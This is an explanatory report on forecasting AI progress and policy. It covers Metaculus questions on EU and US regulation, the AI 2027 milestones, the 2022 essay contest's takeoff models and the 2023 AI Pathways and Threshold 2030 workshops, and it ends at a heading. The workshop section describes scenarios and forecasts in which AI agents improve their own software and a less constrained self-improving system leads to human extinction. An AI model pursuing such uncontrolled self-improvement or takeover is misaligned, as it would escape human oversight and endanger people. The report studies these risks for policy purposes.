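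RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* The question later joined the Future of AI series. Its 92 forecasters ended at 99%, and Metaculus resolved it Yes on July 12, 2024, the day the EU published the Act. The final text uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models", so the resolver had to accept the two terms as equivalent.

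Metaculus did not wait for the rules to apply to anyone, which took another year. This kind of choice became more important in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before many of those duties were due to start. If a question had asked whether the EU would regulate high-risk AI by the end of 2026, both yes and no would be defensible, because the Act has been law since 2024 but companies do not yet have to follow that part. Forecasters need to know whether a question concerns adoption, entry into force, application or enforcement.

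In November 2025 Metaculus opened a one-day question, *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025), about models with "systemic risk". The 85 forecasters, who may have included bots, gave a 35% chance of a designation by the end of the year. The word "designate" can mislead, because a model can fall into this class without a formal decision by the Commission. The Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold has systemic risk.

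The crowd did badly on an older Metaculus question, *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?*, where 26 forecasters ended at 25% and the answer was Yes. The baseline score was −142.4, about what a constant forecast of 19% would have received. The peer score was still 16.5, so the typical forecaster did even worse. The question appears to concern a non-binding 2017 resolution in which the Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for some robots, and no robot gained any rights. A forecaster who correctly doubted that the EU would make AI a legal person still lost heavily. The crowd's negative baseline score is also almost four times as large as its gain on the negotiating mandate, so an average over these few questions would mostly reflect this one.

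In the US, forecasters have mainly been asked whether the federal government would act at all. The Metaculus question *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* had a deadline at the end of 2025. The prediction stood at 65% with 25 forecasters and had fallen to 1% by October 2025. Some of this decline was bound to happen as the deadline approached, but 65% was a high starting point given that Congress passes few technology laws.

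The Astral Codex Ten contest for 2026 has a similar question with more careful wording. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a copy on a play-money prediction market, reproduces the Metaculus criteria. The answer is Yes if a federal law or executive order places at least one new AI safety requirement on a private developer or deployer during 2026. Mandatory risk assessments, incident reports and limits on deployment would qualify, as long as they depend on a model's general capability rather than a particular use or audience. Rules on privacy, copyright or federal purchasing don't count.

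These exclusions matter because governments often regulate AI one use at a time. In the spring of 2026, a Senate committee approved a bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks, according to a Manifold trader. The bill probably wouldn't qualify, since it concerns one kind of product. The same trader reported that the White House was studying a system for vetting new models before release, which could qualify.

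In July 2026, the Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had 820 forecasters and a forecast of 21%. Beside the forecast, users had listed a report that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model, which they thought made a Yes more likely, and a "watered down" executive order, which they thought made it less likely. The question could still resolve No even if the government had real influence over releases in 2026, because a company may change its plans in response to a request that isn't a requirement.

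The contest question's 21% forecast covers only one year, yet it was nearly as high as the 25% chance forecasters gave in October 2025 that the federal government would mandate safety checks for AI models at any time before January 20, 2029. Forecasters may have come to expect more federal regulation, or the difference may arise because the contest question counts a broader list of requirements. Forecasts for specific rules can be much higher. In June 2026, 59 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that the US would pass a law before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models.

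### Where the AI 2027 milestones stand

The scenario's financial predictions have been its most accurate. Its main company is fictional, so the comparisons below use whichever real company was ahead, or OpenAI. Most of the figures come from the review by Lifland and Kokotajlo, and the rest come from the 2026 reports on revenue and valuations.

| Milestone | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
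| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading US company's lead over rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Annualised revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | OpenAI: nearly $50 billion; Anthropic: probably more |
| Valuation, 2026 | $2.5 trillion | Anthropic: over $1 trillion, briefly over $2 trillion |

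The estimate for Anthropic is indirect. Todd counted about $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July 2026. OpenAI's run rate grew by roughly 70% in the third quarter to nearly $50 billion, so it must have been around $30 billion at the end of June. If Todd's count included partner sales in full, OpenAI's figure could have been almost $50 billion by the end of July. That leaves $50 billion to $70 billion for Anthropic in July, and its revenue has had several months to grow since. A comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, also described revenue as ahead of the scenario.

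Politics has moved more slowly than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' work into one national effort around mid-2026, but there was no public sign of this by then.

Forecasters from FutureSearch studied the authors' timelines before the scenario was published and expected superhuman coding systems to take longer than the authors did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The scenario seemed "farfetched" to them then, but a year later they found many of its specific predictions uncomfortably close to reality. Several of the authors moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and two of them moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026.

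The milestones that matter most to the scenario are harder to check than revenue. In the scenario, by the end of 2026 AI makes software research at the leading laboratory 1.9 times as fast and completes coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with an 80% success rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo found the research speed-up well behind schedule in early 2026, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. The evidence for any such figure is poor. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them about twice as fast at coding, but in a controlled trial, early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down.

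None of this shows whether AI will automate its own development in 2027, and Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could be very confident either way by the end of 2026. The Metaculus series is too young to have a meaningful record, and its $100 billion revenue question, for example, is not due to resolve until January 2028.

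## What did the AI essay contests add to the numbers?

Fortified essays contain quantified forecasts and develop their arguments from forecasting questions. The writer can explain the reasoning behind a probability, explore its implications and recommend action. A forecast alone, such as the 50% chance of $100 billion in revenue for a leading AI company in 2027, does not show whether the doubters expected weak demand or a shortage of chips, or what an investor or a government should do. Forecasters sometimes discuss these things in comments, but Metaculus acknowledged in 2022 that it did not directly reward them for it, and it hoped the essays would fill the gap.

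### The contest and its rules

The AI Progress Essay Contest ran from February 8 to April 16, 2022, and awarded the AI Progress Tournament's $6,500 Dreyfus Prize. Metaculus linked 78 questions to the contest. Essays could be up to 3,000 words long and had to include at least three forecasts from the contest's list of related questions.

Under Metaculus's published rules, expert judges based two-thirds of the score on quality, including originality, clear writing and an understanding of both AI and forecasting. They based the other third on relevance to the medium- and long-term future of AI, especially transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Metaculus received just over 20 entries and chose five winning essays by four people, including two essays by Ege Erdil.

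### How quickly would advanced AI transform the economy?

Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff* estimates how long a "takeoff" would last, from the arrival of AGI to a radical transformation of the world. Let x be the yearly output of AI systems and f the resources that people spend on improving them, both as fractions of today's gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output. Before AGI, human effort limits progress, so AI's output grows at the rate

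dx/dt = r f^(1+B)

After AGI, AI's own output can also go into improving AI:

dx/dt = r (x + f)^(1+B)

Here r sets the speed and B the degree of acceleration. If B is above zero, growth keeps accelerating until the equation gives an infinite output at a finite date, which Erdil calls the singularity. If x₀ is the amount of resources going into AI when AGI arrives, the time until that date is

t = x₀^(−B) ÷ (B × r)

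Erdil took B = 0.5 from David Roodman, who had fitted a similar equation to the history of GWP. He estimated r from the AI industry. Revenue from AI software was about $50 billion in 2021 and he expected $60 billion in 2022, while investment was about $100 billion. As fractions of GWP, revenue was growing by about 0.0001 a year and investment was 0.001, so

r ≈ 0.0001 ÷ 0.001^1.5 ≈ 3

The equivalent figure for human economic history is about 0.05. If AGI arrived immediately and the whole world economy went into improving it, x₀ would be 1 and the singularity would come after 1 ÷ (0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. GWP would double in the first 70 days. Erdil thought this was too fast, because spending so much at once would drive up the price of chips and everything else AI needs.

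Erdil then put a probability distribution on each input and got a median of three months, with the middle half of the results between one month and a year. This shorter estimate depends on AGI arriving very late. In the median case, the world economy is 90 times its 2022 size and devotes about 7% of its output to AI, so x₀ is about 6. An economy that doubles every 20 years would take about 130 years to grow that much. When he used the Metaculus crowd's earlier dates for AGI, the median rose to one year.

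The result also depends heavily on the investment figure. In a LessWrong discussion of *Hyperbolic takeoff*, a commenter's figures implied that researchers' time on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had cost about $20 million. Erdil thought this was too low, but in any case preferred to use total investment across the field. If the true total were a third of his figure, r would be about five times as high (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2) and the eight months would shrink to seven weeks.

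Nothing in the real economy becomes infinite. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this kind of growth would probably end once the cycles of improvement could get no shorter, and that equations like Erdil's tend to ignore how long a cycle takes.

Erdil also modelled AI gradually taking over the work of AI research. With B at 0.5, explosive growth starts once AI's weighted share of the work passes two-thirds. He had too little data to estimate how fast the share would rise, so he tried many possibilities. AGI was usually visible a year or two in advance, with the economy typically growing by 30% to 70% in the last year before the singularity. He gave even odds that GWP would double over four years before it first doubled in one, a common test of whether a takeoff is slow.

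Other researchers later worked on the stage he left open. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two models, by Tom Davidson and Epoch AI, that split AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute is needed to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all.

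Marius Hobbhahn asked what the Metaculus crowd believed about the same subject. His essay, *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, called a takeoff fast if superintelligence, AI better than humans at essentially everything, followed AGI within two years. He compared the crowd's median answers on about a dozen questions, including these:

| Event | Median in early 2022 |
|---|---|
| AGI, easier definition | 2042 |
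| AGI, stricter definition | 2057 |
| From easier AGI to superintelligence | 13.5 months on one question, 7.15 on another |
| GWP 30% above every previous year | 2098 |
| GWP growth above 10% a year, averaged over ten years | 2131 |
| First Nobel Prize won by an AI | 2192 |

The first three rows conflict. The definition of superintelligence was harder to meet than even the stricter definition of AGI, yet the crowd's answers implied that superintelligence would arrive around 2043, 14 years before AGI under the stricter definition. Hobbhahn suggested that different people might have answered the different questions. One person could hold all three views only by expecting AGI to improve slowly if it arrives early and quickly if it arrives late. Erdil's model has that pattern, but it is far too weak to explain the gap.

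The economic answers are easier to reconcile. Forecasters gave a 70% chance that gross world product would grow by 30% in a single year within 15 years of AGI. If such growth requires AGI, the chance of seeing it by a given date can reach 50% only once the chance of AGI by that date is above 71% (0.5 ÷ 0.7), which could be decades after the median date for AGI. Hobbhahn cautiously read these answers as mild evidence for a slow takeoff, but they are also consistent with forecasters expecting a fast takeoff and thinking AGI might take a very long time.

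By October 31, 2022, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the Metaculus medians for weak and strong AGI, apparently under the same two definitions, were 2028 and 2040. They had moved by 14 and 17 years in about half a year, but were still 12 years apart. A February 2026 copy of a question by Aldred and Barnett (2023), *When will we have transformative AI?*, shows a median of May 2040. On a related question, forecasters expected about four years between AGI and the first year in which GWP is 25% above every previous year. That looks more coherent than the 2022 answers, though forecasters had already predicted fast takeoffs when asked directly in 2022.

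### How likely is a break in economic growth?

Erdil's other winning essay, *Phase transitions and AGI*, draws on economic history rather than AI's technical progress. It uses estimates by the economist Robin Hanson, who divides history into phases with different growth rates. World output doubled roughly every 100,000 years when people lived by foraging and every 1,000 years under farming, and it has doubled every 10 to 20 years since industrialisation. The phases lasted very different lengths of time but contained similar numbers of doublings: 8.9 for foraging, 7.5 for farming and about 10 so far for industry.

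Erdil assumed that a phase has the same chance of ending during each doubling. Nobody knows that chance, so he started from a standard "uninformative" prior and updated it on the two completed phases and the ten doublings of the current one. He ran a simulation, but the calculation also has a simple solution. The chance that the industrial phase lasts at least d more doublings is

(26.4 ÷ (26.4 + d))²

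where 26.4 is the total number of doublings so far (8.9 + 7.5 + 10) and the exponent is the number of completed phases. The chance falls to 50% at about 11 doublings, close to the median of about 10 that Metaculus reported.

For two doublings, or about 40 years, the formula gives 0.86, which leaves a 14% chance that the phase ends sooner. The odds are therefore 0.14 to 0.86, or about 1 to 6. To make a break within two doublings as likely as not, someone would need evidence six times as probable in a world where the break is that close as in one where it is not. Erdil thought AI progress came nowhere near this standard. (Metaculus' summary of the essay applies the factor of six to the next 20 years. That is only one doubling, for which the factor would be about 13.)

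The conclusion rests on two completed phases, and critics questioned whether those were separate. In a LessWrong discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI*, one critic cited estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781. At that rate it doubled about every 115 years, far faster than expected for a farming economy, which suggests gradual acceleration rather than a jump. Erdil conceded that the picture was "less clear than I'd previously thought". Another commenter argued that evidence about AI itself should easily outweigh a prior based on so little data.

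In the same discussion, Erdil said that hyperbolic growth fits the historical data badly and that he did not expect it after AGI. Yet his first essay predicts hyperbolic growth after AGI, and its value for B comes from fitting a hyperbolic curve to historical data. If his objection is right, the estimates of three and eight months lose much of their support. The judges rewarded both essays, but readers cannot simply combine the essays' forecasts.

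World economic growth has not accelerated since 2022. This is weak evidence for Erdil's view, because he also argued that a new phase would come with less than ten years' warning. The evidence from AI has become much stronger. In 2022 he cited a Metaculus forecast that OpenAI's GPT models would take four to five years to earn $1 billion. By the end of 2025, the company's annualised revenue was about $20 billion.

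Erdil's expectations seem to have changed considerably since his essay, which called Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055 "extremely optimistic". In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined whether AI could speed up world growth roughly tenfold, weighing three possible causes, such as a rapidly expanding AI workforce, against nine counterarguments. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil said he expected AI that could fully replace a remote worker around 2045. Such AI might arrive some years before growth accelerates, but the date is still hard to reconcile with his scepticism in 2022.

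A fourth winning essay, by steven0461 (2022), *Looking ahead to 2050*, took the opposite starting point. It assumed that transformative AI would not arrive by 2050 and asked why. Of about a dozen scenarios, steven0461 considered three the most likely:

- "Hard AI" (21%), in which a transformative model needs much more compute than expected
- "Stabilized World" (16%), in which regulators or others coordinate to prevent or delay major investment in advanced AI
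- "Ruined World" (14%), in which a catastrophe comes first

These percentages are shares of the cases without transformative AI, so they do not measure how likely such a future is. Metaculus has since asked about that more directly. On *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), 99 forecasters gave a 5% chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. That figure excludes any future in which a world war stops AI research. On *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 220 forecasters gave 12% to "AI-Fizzle", in which AI progress stalls.

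Neither number distinguishes a world where AI is technically difficult from one where governments hold it back, but that difference matters for deciding whether regulation could work. Governments have so far done little to bring about a Stabilized World. The EU has postponed some of its AI rules, and the largest training runs have kept growing.

### Which advances surprised forecasters?

The remaining winner, AABoyles, tested whether recent AI progress had surprised the Metaculus community. *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* starts from a tweet by OpenAI's Miles Brundage about problems that had recently been hard for AI, and looks for Metaculus questions on each. AABoyles took it as a sign of surprise when a forecast date kept moving closer, but admitted this measure was crude.

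Programming and StarCraft were clear surprises. Before DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional StarCraft player in January 2019, forecasters had expected such a victory to be 18 months away. AABoyles found a partial surprise in image generation and none in protein folding, poker or the Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. Three other fields were still undecided.

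The forecasters deserve little credit for the three "no" results. Metaculus asked about protein folding when DeepMind's system was already close to the target. Its poker question expired two years before the breakthrough, and the organisers of the Winograd competition cancelled it. AABoyles concluded only that AI could surprise forecasters, which was reason enough to prepare early for transformative AI.

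AABoyles also thought the crowd was too pessimistic about AI writing harder programs, and the high scores on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 support that view. Prieto's later analysis for Open Philanthropy supports the broader claim, but only for benchmarks. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* qualified the StarCraft result, noting that AlphaStar beat 99.8% of human players but never the champions, and knew of no progress since 2019.

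### What the prizes rewarded

The contest's most useful result may have been Hobbhahn's comparison of the crowd's answers to different questions. Each answer looked reasonable on its own, and Metaculus had no score that penalised forecasters for contradicting themselves on another question. A policymaker who read only the question about superintelligence would have formed a very different view from one who read only the question about Nobel Prizes.

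Erdil's models were also useful because readers could see each assumption and argue about it. Readers later examined Cotra's forecast in the same way, discussing on Astral Codex Ten whether a bad estimate of one parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress, had ruined it. Explicit models make errors easier to find, but they can also make a prior opinion look like the result of a calculation. One reader suspected that social pressure had settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that with a better estimate of algorithmic progress, Cotra would have adjusted other parameters to keep the result sounding reasonable.

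The judges had to choose winners long before anyone could know who was right. They could reward a good argument, but nobody lost money for a bad forecast. A scored tournament has the opposite weakness, because a forecaster can win without explaining anything.

It also did little to interpret the AI Progress Tournament, although synthesizing some of the tournament's forecasts was one of the judging criteria. Erdil, Hobbhahn and AABoyles relied mostly on other Metaculus questions, about AGI, world growth and older milestones. The tournament's many forecasts of benchmark scores and paper counts were probably harder to write an essay about.

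There were too few entries for the winners to represent the range of opinion about AI. The suggested topics narrowed the range further. They included whether more compute would produce human-level performance, whether deep learning was enough for transformative AI and how many researchers would work on AI safety, but not, for example, privacy or copyright. Sceptics were welcome, but they had to be interested enough in transformative AI to write about why it might not come. At least one entry had a different focus. *The next five years*, which did not win, used near-term forecasts to check whether the excitement about AI on Twitter was justified.

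### Later prizes for written reasoning

More recent Metaculus projects have tended to reward comments rather than essays. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a research non-profit, offered $5,000 for comments on questions about two possible AI futures, and the 2026 labour forecasting project also has a comment prize. Comments are quicker to write, and other forecasters can use them while a question is still open. But a comment usually concerns one question, so it is poorly suited to a comparison like Hobbhahn's.

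Essay prizes have continued elsewhere, including the Manifund Essay Prize, which had a category for forecasting that is useful for decisions. According to *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the organiser had planned one winner in each of three categories but liked the entries enough to choose 12.

Open Philanthropy ran a larger contest in 2023, separate from Metaculus. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions on when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. Six winning entries shared $225,000, about 35 times the Metaculus prize pool, and the smallest prize was $25,000.

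The judges also used a different standard for winning. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, they looked for considerations that changed their own beliefs. This measures an essay's value to the funder more directly than a quality score does, though the result depends on what the judges believed beforehand. Schukraft accepted that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

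One of the two top prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Zach Freitas-Groff, who won a second prize, estimated the risk of an AI takeover from historical comparisons, much as Erdil had done for economic growth. Open Philanthropy had been looking for challenges to its views. The winners were generally more sceptical of AI risk than it was, but they did not change the judges' minds very much.

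Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the XPT tournament. It praised the results more highly than any of the essays, calling them "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

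## What do research and policy organisations commission?

An organisation that commissions forecasts brings a question, and someone has to turn it into questions that forecasters can answer. Metaculus has done this with partners interested in AI policy and in AI's effect on the economy. Open Philanthropy has bought forecasts of AI risk from another forecasting company.

### From a client's question to a report

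Suppose a think tank wants to know whether it should campaign for limits on the compute used in training. Forecasters can't predict what it should do, so the project needs questions with checkable answers that bear on the choice. These might include how likely the government is to adopt limits anyway, and how likely some harm is with and without them. Metaculus offers either to break the client's problem into new questions or to draw on ones already on the site. Even a clear question is no use to the client if the answer wouldn't affect its decision, for example if the think tank would campaign whether the forecast was 10% or 60%.

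The client also has to choose who forecasts. Anyone can join an open tournament, and the forecasts are usually public, which suits a client that wants to draw attention to a subject as well as get answers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy used an open tournament for its questions on Chinese chips. But participants in open tournaments come and go, and many don't explain their forecasts. Pro Forecasters work as a team to the client's timetable and explain their forecasts. Metaculus selects them based on their results over several years.

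Metaculus also runs workshops, where experts and stakeholders work through a problem in live sessions. Participants can supply technical knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. But the groups are small, and people who talk before they forecast can adopt each other's mistakes.

Clients often need the reasons for a forecast as much as the number. Chevalier, in *Predictions as Public Works Project*, wrote for Metaculus that newcomers "do not know what to do with a 75% forecast". *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* gives an example of missing reasons. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had 50 superforecasters study the origins of Covid-19. Its report listed the kinds of evidence they had used, such as base rates and the views of intelligence agencies, but not the evidence itself. The omission is more serious because ten of the 50 dissented.

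A commissioned report can be short. Coefficient Giving commissioned Pro forecasts on the budgets of two US science agencies, which Metaculus published as an eight-page report in September 2025. The Pros thought the National Science Foundation faced the greater risk for 2026, because the House and Senate proposals were $2 billion apart, but they expected the outcome to be closer to the Senate's figure. Knowing the reason helps the client see what to watch if the forecast starts to look wrong.

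The Pros contributed to the 65-page Our World in Data report, in which AI matters well beyond the three questions on compute and investment. They expected AI to drive much of the next century's growth in productivity, and they counted an AI disaster among the risks to the world's population. Metaculus hoped to give Our World in Data useful insights, but Our World in Data publishes statistics and had no particular decision that depended on the answers. Metaculus also worked with the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, on a joint report about AI and nuclear risk, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024).

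### The 2023 AI Pathways workshop

The AI Pathways workshop left an unusually detailed public record. Metaculus organised it with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. Anthony Aguirre has roles at both organisations. Metaculus released the results in May 2023 and described the project as support for US policymakers, but did not say whether FLI paid for it.

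About 20 people took part over two days, in groups that combined technical AI experts, policy experts and at least one Pro Forecaster. Each published probability is the median of only five or six answers on average, so one person's change of mind could move it noticeably. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning they could easily change.

The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030. These differed in how suddenly AI advances, whether one system or several are in the lead, and how far companies and countries cooperate:

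- "The Pause Perdures": society decides to stop at about the level of GPT-5 and enforces the limit through laws and norms.
- "Gatekeeper": a multinational non-governmental organisation controls the only system that is arguably superintelligent, and helps to prevent rivals.
- "Accelerando, Diminuendo": competing companies build many powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply without most people knowing.
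- "Crash on Takeoff": cautious developers build AGI in 2026, but another company secretly uses a less constrained system to improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The experts then listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. For the 20 or so most important developments, the organisers looked for relevant US policies and forms of cooperation between laboratories, and wrote forecasting questions about them. In some questions they asked how likely a policy was if a particular event happened first, and in others how likely an outcome was with and without a policy.

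| Policy | Chance of adoption | Forecast effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on compute | 15% by 2027 | Somewhat more leading laboratories |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs | 15% by 2026 | Little effect on the number of laboratories |
| Chip firmware that tracks use | 7% by 2028 | Little effect on the number of laboratories |
| API restrictions | 7% by 2027 | Self-improvement 67% likely, not 90% |
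| API restrictions and export controls on models | 5% by 2027 | Self-improvement 60% likely, not 90% |
| US–China treaty on openness about training runs | 16% by 2030 | None published |

By early 2023, programmers had built tools such as Auto-GPT, in which a language model pursues a goal by calling itself repeatedly. The participants considered whether such an agent might improve its "wrapper", the software around the model. Restrictions on APIs, the channels through which programs send requests to one another, would stop models from calling themselves in this way. Export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the US to release an open-source model above a stated level of power. The 90% is less alarming than it sounds, because improving a wrapper is a much narrower task than designing a better model.

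Metaculus concluded that participants were most optimistic about these two policies, though export controls could hold back open-source developers. The ranking depends partly on which questions the organisers chose. They measured the hardware policies by their effect on the number of leading laboratories and the software policies by their effect on self-improvement. They published no forecast of self-improvement with and without compute limits, so we cannot conclude from the numbers that API restrictions would work better than compute limits. The group that discussed compute limits thought they would slow AI enough to outweigh any harm from a closer race.

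In the forecasts behind that discussion, compute limits raised the chance of more than ten leading developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the front-runners could no longer extend their lead by using more compute. Yet participants also expected only about four developers to be at the forefront when transformative AI arrives, with half of the probability between two and seven. The two forecasts are consistent if participants expected most developers to fall behind before then. Alternatively, different people may have answered the two questions.

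The participants gave a 70% chance that a for-profit company would develop the first transformative AI, and a 50% chance that three of the largest laboratories would jointly commit to restraint before 2027. They put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 2%, and the chance of a "moderate" catastrophe by then at 80%. The definition of a moderate catastrophe was generous, covering any disaster that led a head of state or senior minister from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly.

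Several forecasts have since come due, and the participants were too pessimistic about at least one policy. They gave only a 15% chance that reporting large training runs would become compulsory by 2026, but President Biden signed an executive order requiring it in October 2023, about five months after the results came out. The order did not last, so the answer would have been different if the question had asked whether the rule was still in force at the deadline. The participants also gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, which happened well before the deadline. They were right to doubt that the US would limit compute by 2025.

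### How a conditional forecast ranks a policy

The forecasts on API restrictions show how a client might use such numbers. Participants thought self-improvement 90% likely without the restrictions and 67% likely with them, a gap of 23 percentage points. If the restrictions caused the whole gap, a campaign that raised their chance of adoption from 7% to 17% would lower the overall chance of self-improvement by 0.10 × 23, or 2.3 points. For the package of API restrictions and export controls, the gap is 30 points, so on the same assumption an equal rise in the chance of adoption would lower it by 3 points. The package is therefore the better choice if both are equally easy to promote, but they may not be, since participants thought the package less likely to pass.

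The same figures suggest that API restrictions would do little alone. Out of 100 possible futures, the government adopts them in seven, and in five of those it adopts export controls as well. Self-improvement has an average chance of 67% across the seven and 60% across the five. In the two futures with API restrictions only, the chance must be

(7 × 67% − 5 × 60%) ÷ 2 ≈ 85%

which is not far below 90%. Most of the benefit would then come from having both policies. Small changes in the inputs would alter this result a lot, and the inputs are medians from a handful of people. But a client who read only the headline about API restrictions would miss the possibility altogether.

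None of this proves that the policies would reduce the risk. A conditional forecast compares futures in which a government adopts a policy with futures in which it does not, and those futures probably differ in other ways too. Suppose that API restrictions have no effect at all. In 15 of the 100 futures, politicians and laboratories are cautious, self-improvement has a 55% chance, and the government restricts APIs in five. In the other 85, everyone is racing, self-improvement has a 95% chance, and the government restricts APIs in only two. The chance of self-improvement in the seven futures with restrictions is

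(5 × 55% + 2 × 95%) ÷ 7 ≈ 66%

and in the 93 without them it is

(10 × 55% + 83 × 95%) ÷ 93 ≈ 91%

A forecaster who believed all this would give almost the same answers as the workshop but think the policy useless, seeing the restrictions only as a sign of a cautious world.

The error can also hide a real benefit. Participants gave US compute limits by 2025 a 30% chance if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, compared with 10% otherwise. In the story they wrote for "The Pause Perdures", terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty limiting training runs. If governments act mainly after something has gone wrong, policies will be more common in dangerous futures and may look harmful even if they reduce the danger.

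With better wording, forecasters could estimate the chance of self-improvement if Congress narrowly passed a particular bill and if it narrowly rejected the same bill. The two futures would then be much more alike apart from the policy.

Even a well-worded pair of conditional forecasts is hard to check because, as with the question about three laboratories holding back, a forecast can't be tested if its condition isn't met. On another conditional Metaculus question, 12 forecasters expected AI to be able to develop AI software by July 2028 if the US restricted compute before 2026, and by April 2027 if it did not. The US did not restrict compute, so Metaculus annulled the 2028 forecast.

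Metaculus planned another workshop for June 2023 and asked readers how useful they had found the project. Neither Metaculus nor FLI appears to have published results from a second workshop, or an example of a policymaker using results from the first.

### Threshold 2030

FLI also funded a larger event on the economy, Threshold 2030, which Metaculus and the think tank Convergence Analysis hosted in Boston on October 30 and 31, 2024. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Conference Report*, count 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters at the event, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UN and the OECD. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reports 25 experts and a cost of $77,000, and lists the same amount in funding from FLI.

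The attendees considered three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the first, AI systems are better than those of 2024 but still act only when instructed. In the second, they outperform people at 95% of well-defined tasks but need supervision and have difficulty combining tasks. In the third, they outperform people at all cognitive work and can replace nearly any worker.

On the first day, the attendees wrote descriptions of each world. On the second day, they split into five groups and drew diagrams of how AI might affect productivity, the spread of AI itself, income inequality, developing countries and quality of life. A diagram might link the length of clinical trials, which anyone can look up, to the regulation of AI-designed drugs, and then to economy-wide productivity. The diagrams are useful preparation for forecasting because they identify early signs that a client could follow.

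The attendees' written scenarios were far more dramatic than their forecasts. In the third scenario, some described 40% unemployment, with governments paying everyone a basic income. When Metaculus asked what they expected by 2030, they predicted 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians and a rise of about 2% in global unemployment. They expected workers' share of world income to stay about the same, even after a debate in which one side had to argue that it would fall.

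Cheng and colleagues explain the difference partly by the time businesses would need to adopt AI. The forecasts could also be low because a median does not reflect a small chance of very high unemployment. Suppose someone gives the third scenario, with 40% unemployment, a 10% chance and otherwise expects 5%. Their median forecast is still 5%, although the average is 8.5%. A government planning its welfare budget would care about that 10% chance. The conference summary gives no probabilities for the three scenarios, so readers cannot tell how much of this risk the forecasts leave out.

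The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Experts expected growth of around 4% if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. Economists gave the most rapid scenario a 14% chance.

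That study also compared policies more directly than the AI Pathways workshop did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists predicted that job retraining would raise labour force participation by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people, in the rapid scenario. Differences in AI progress cannot explain this effect because the economists estimated it within a single scenario. The estimate is still an opinion about cause and effect, but it addresses the question a policymaker would ask.

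Threshold 2030 produced questions as well as answers. The attendees wrote more than 80 and chose five as the most important to track:

- how many workers AI will eventually replace completely
- world unemployment
- labour's share of world income
- the median person's daily income
- whether AI will outperform professional forecasters

The first is hard to resolve because "eventually" has no date. Metaculus opened a question on the third, *Global Labor Share of GDP in 2030* (2024), which has no comments. Its 25 forecasters estimate 52%, and the answer is due in 2032. Metaculus returned to jobs on a larger scale with its 2026 labour forecasts.

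Convergence Analysis, one of the organisers of the Threshold 2030 conference, credits it with new research priorities and collaborations, and built on it for a project on economic policy after AGI. The same review names government consultations that drew on Convergence Analysis's other work, including a US proposal on reporting by AI developers, but mentions nothing similar for Threshold 2030. The review appeared only a month after the full conference report, so governments had had little time to respond.

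### Foresight's AI Pathways Tournament and the RAND challenge

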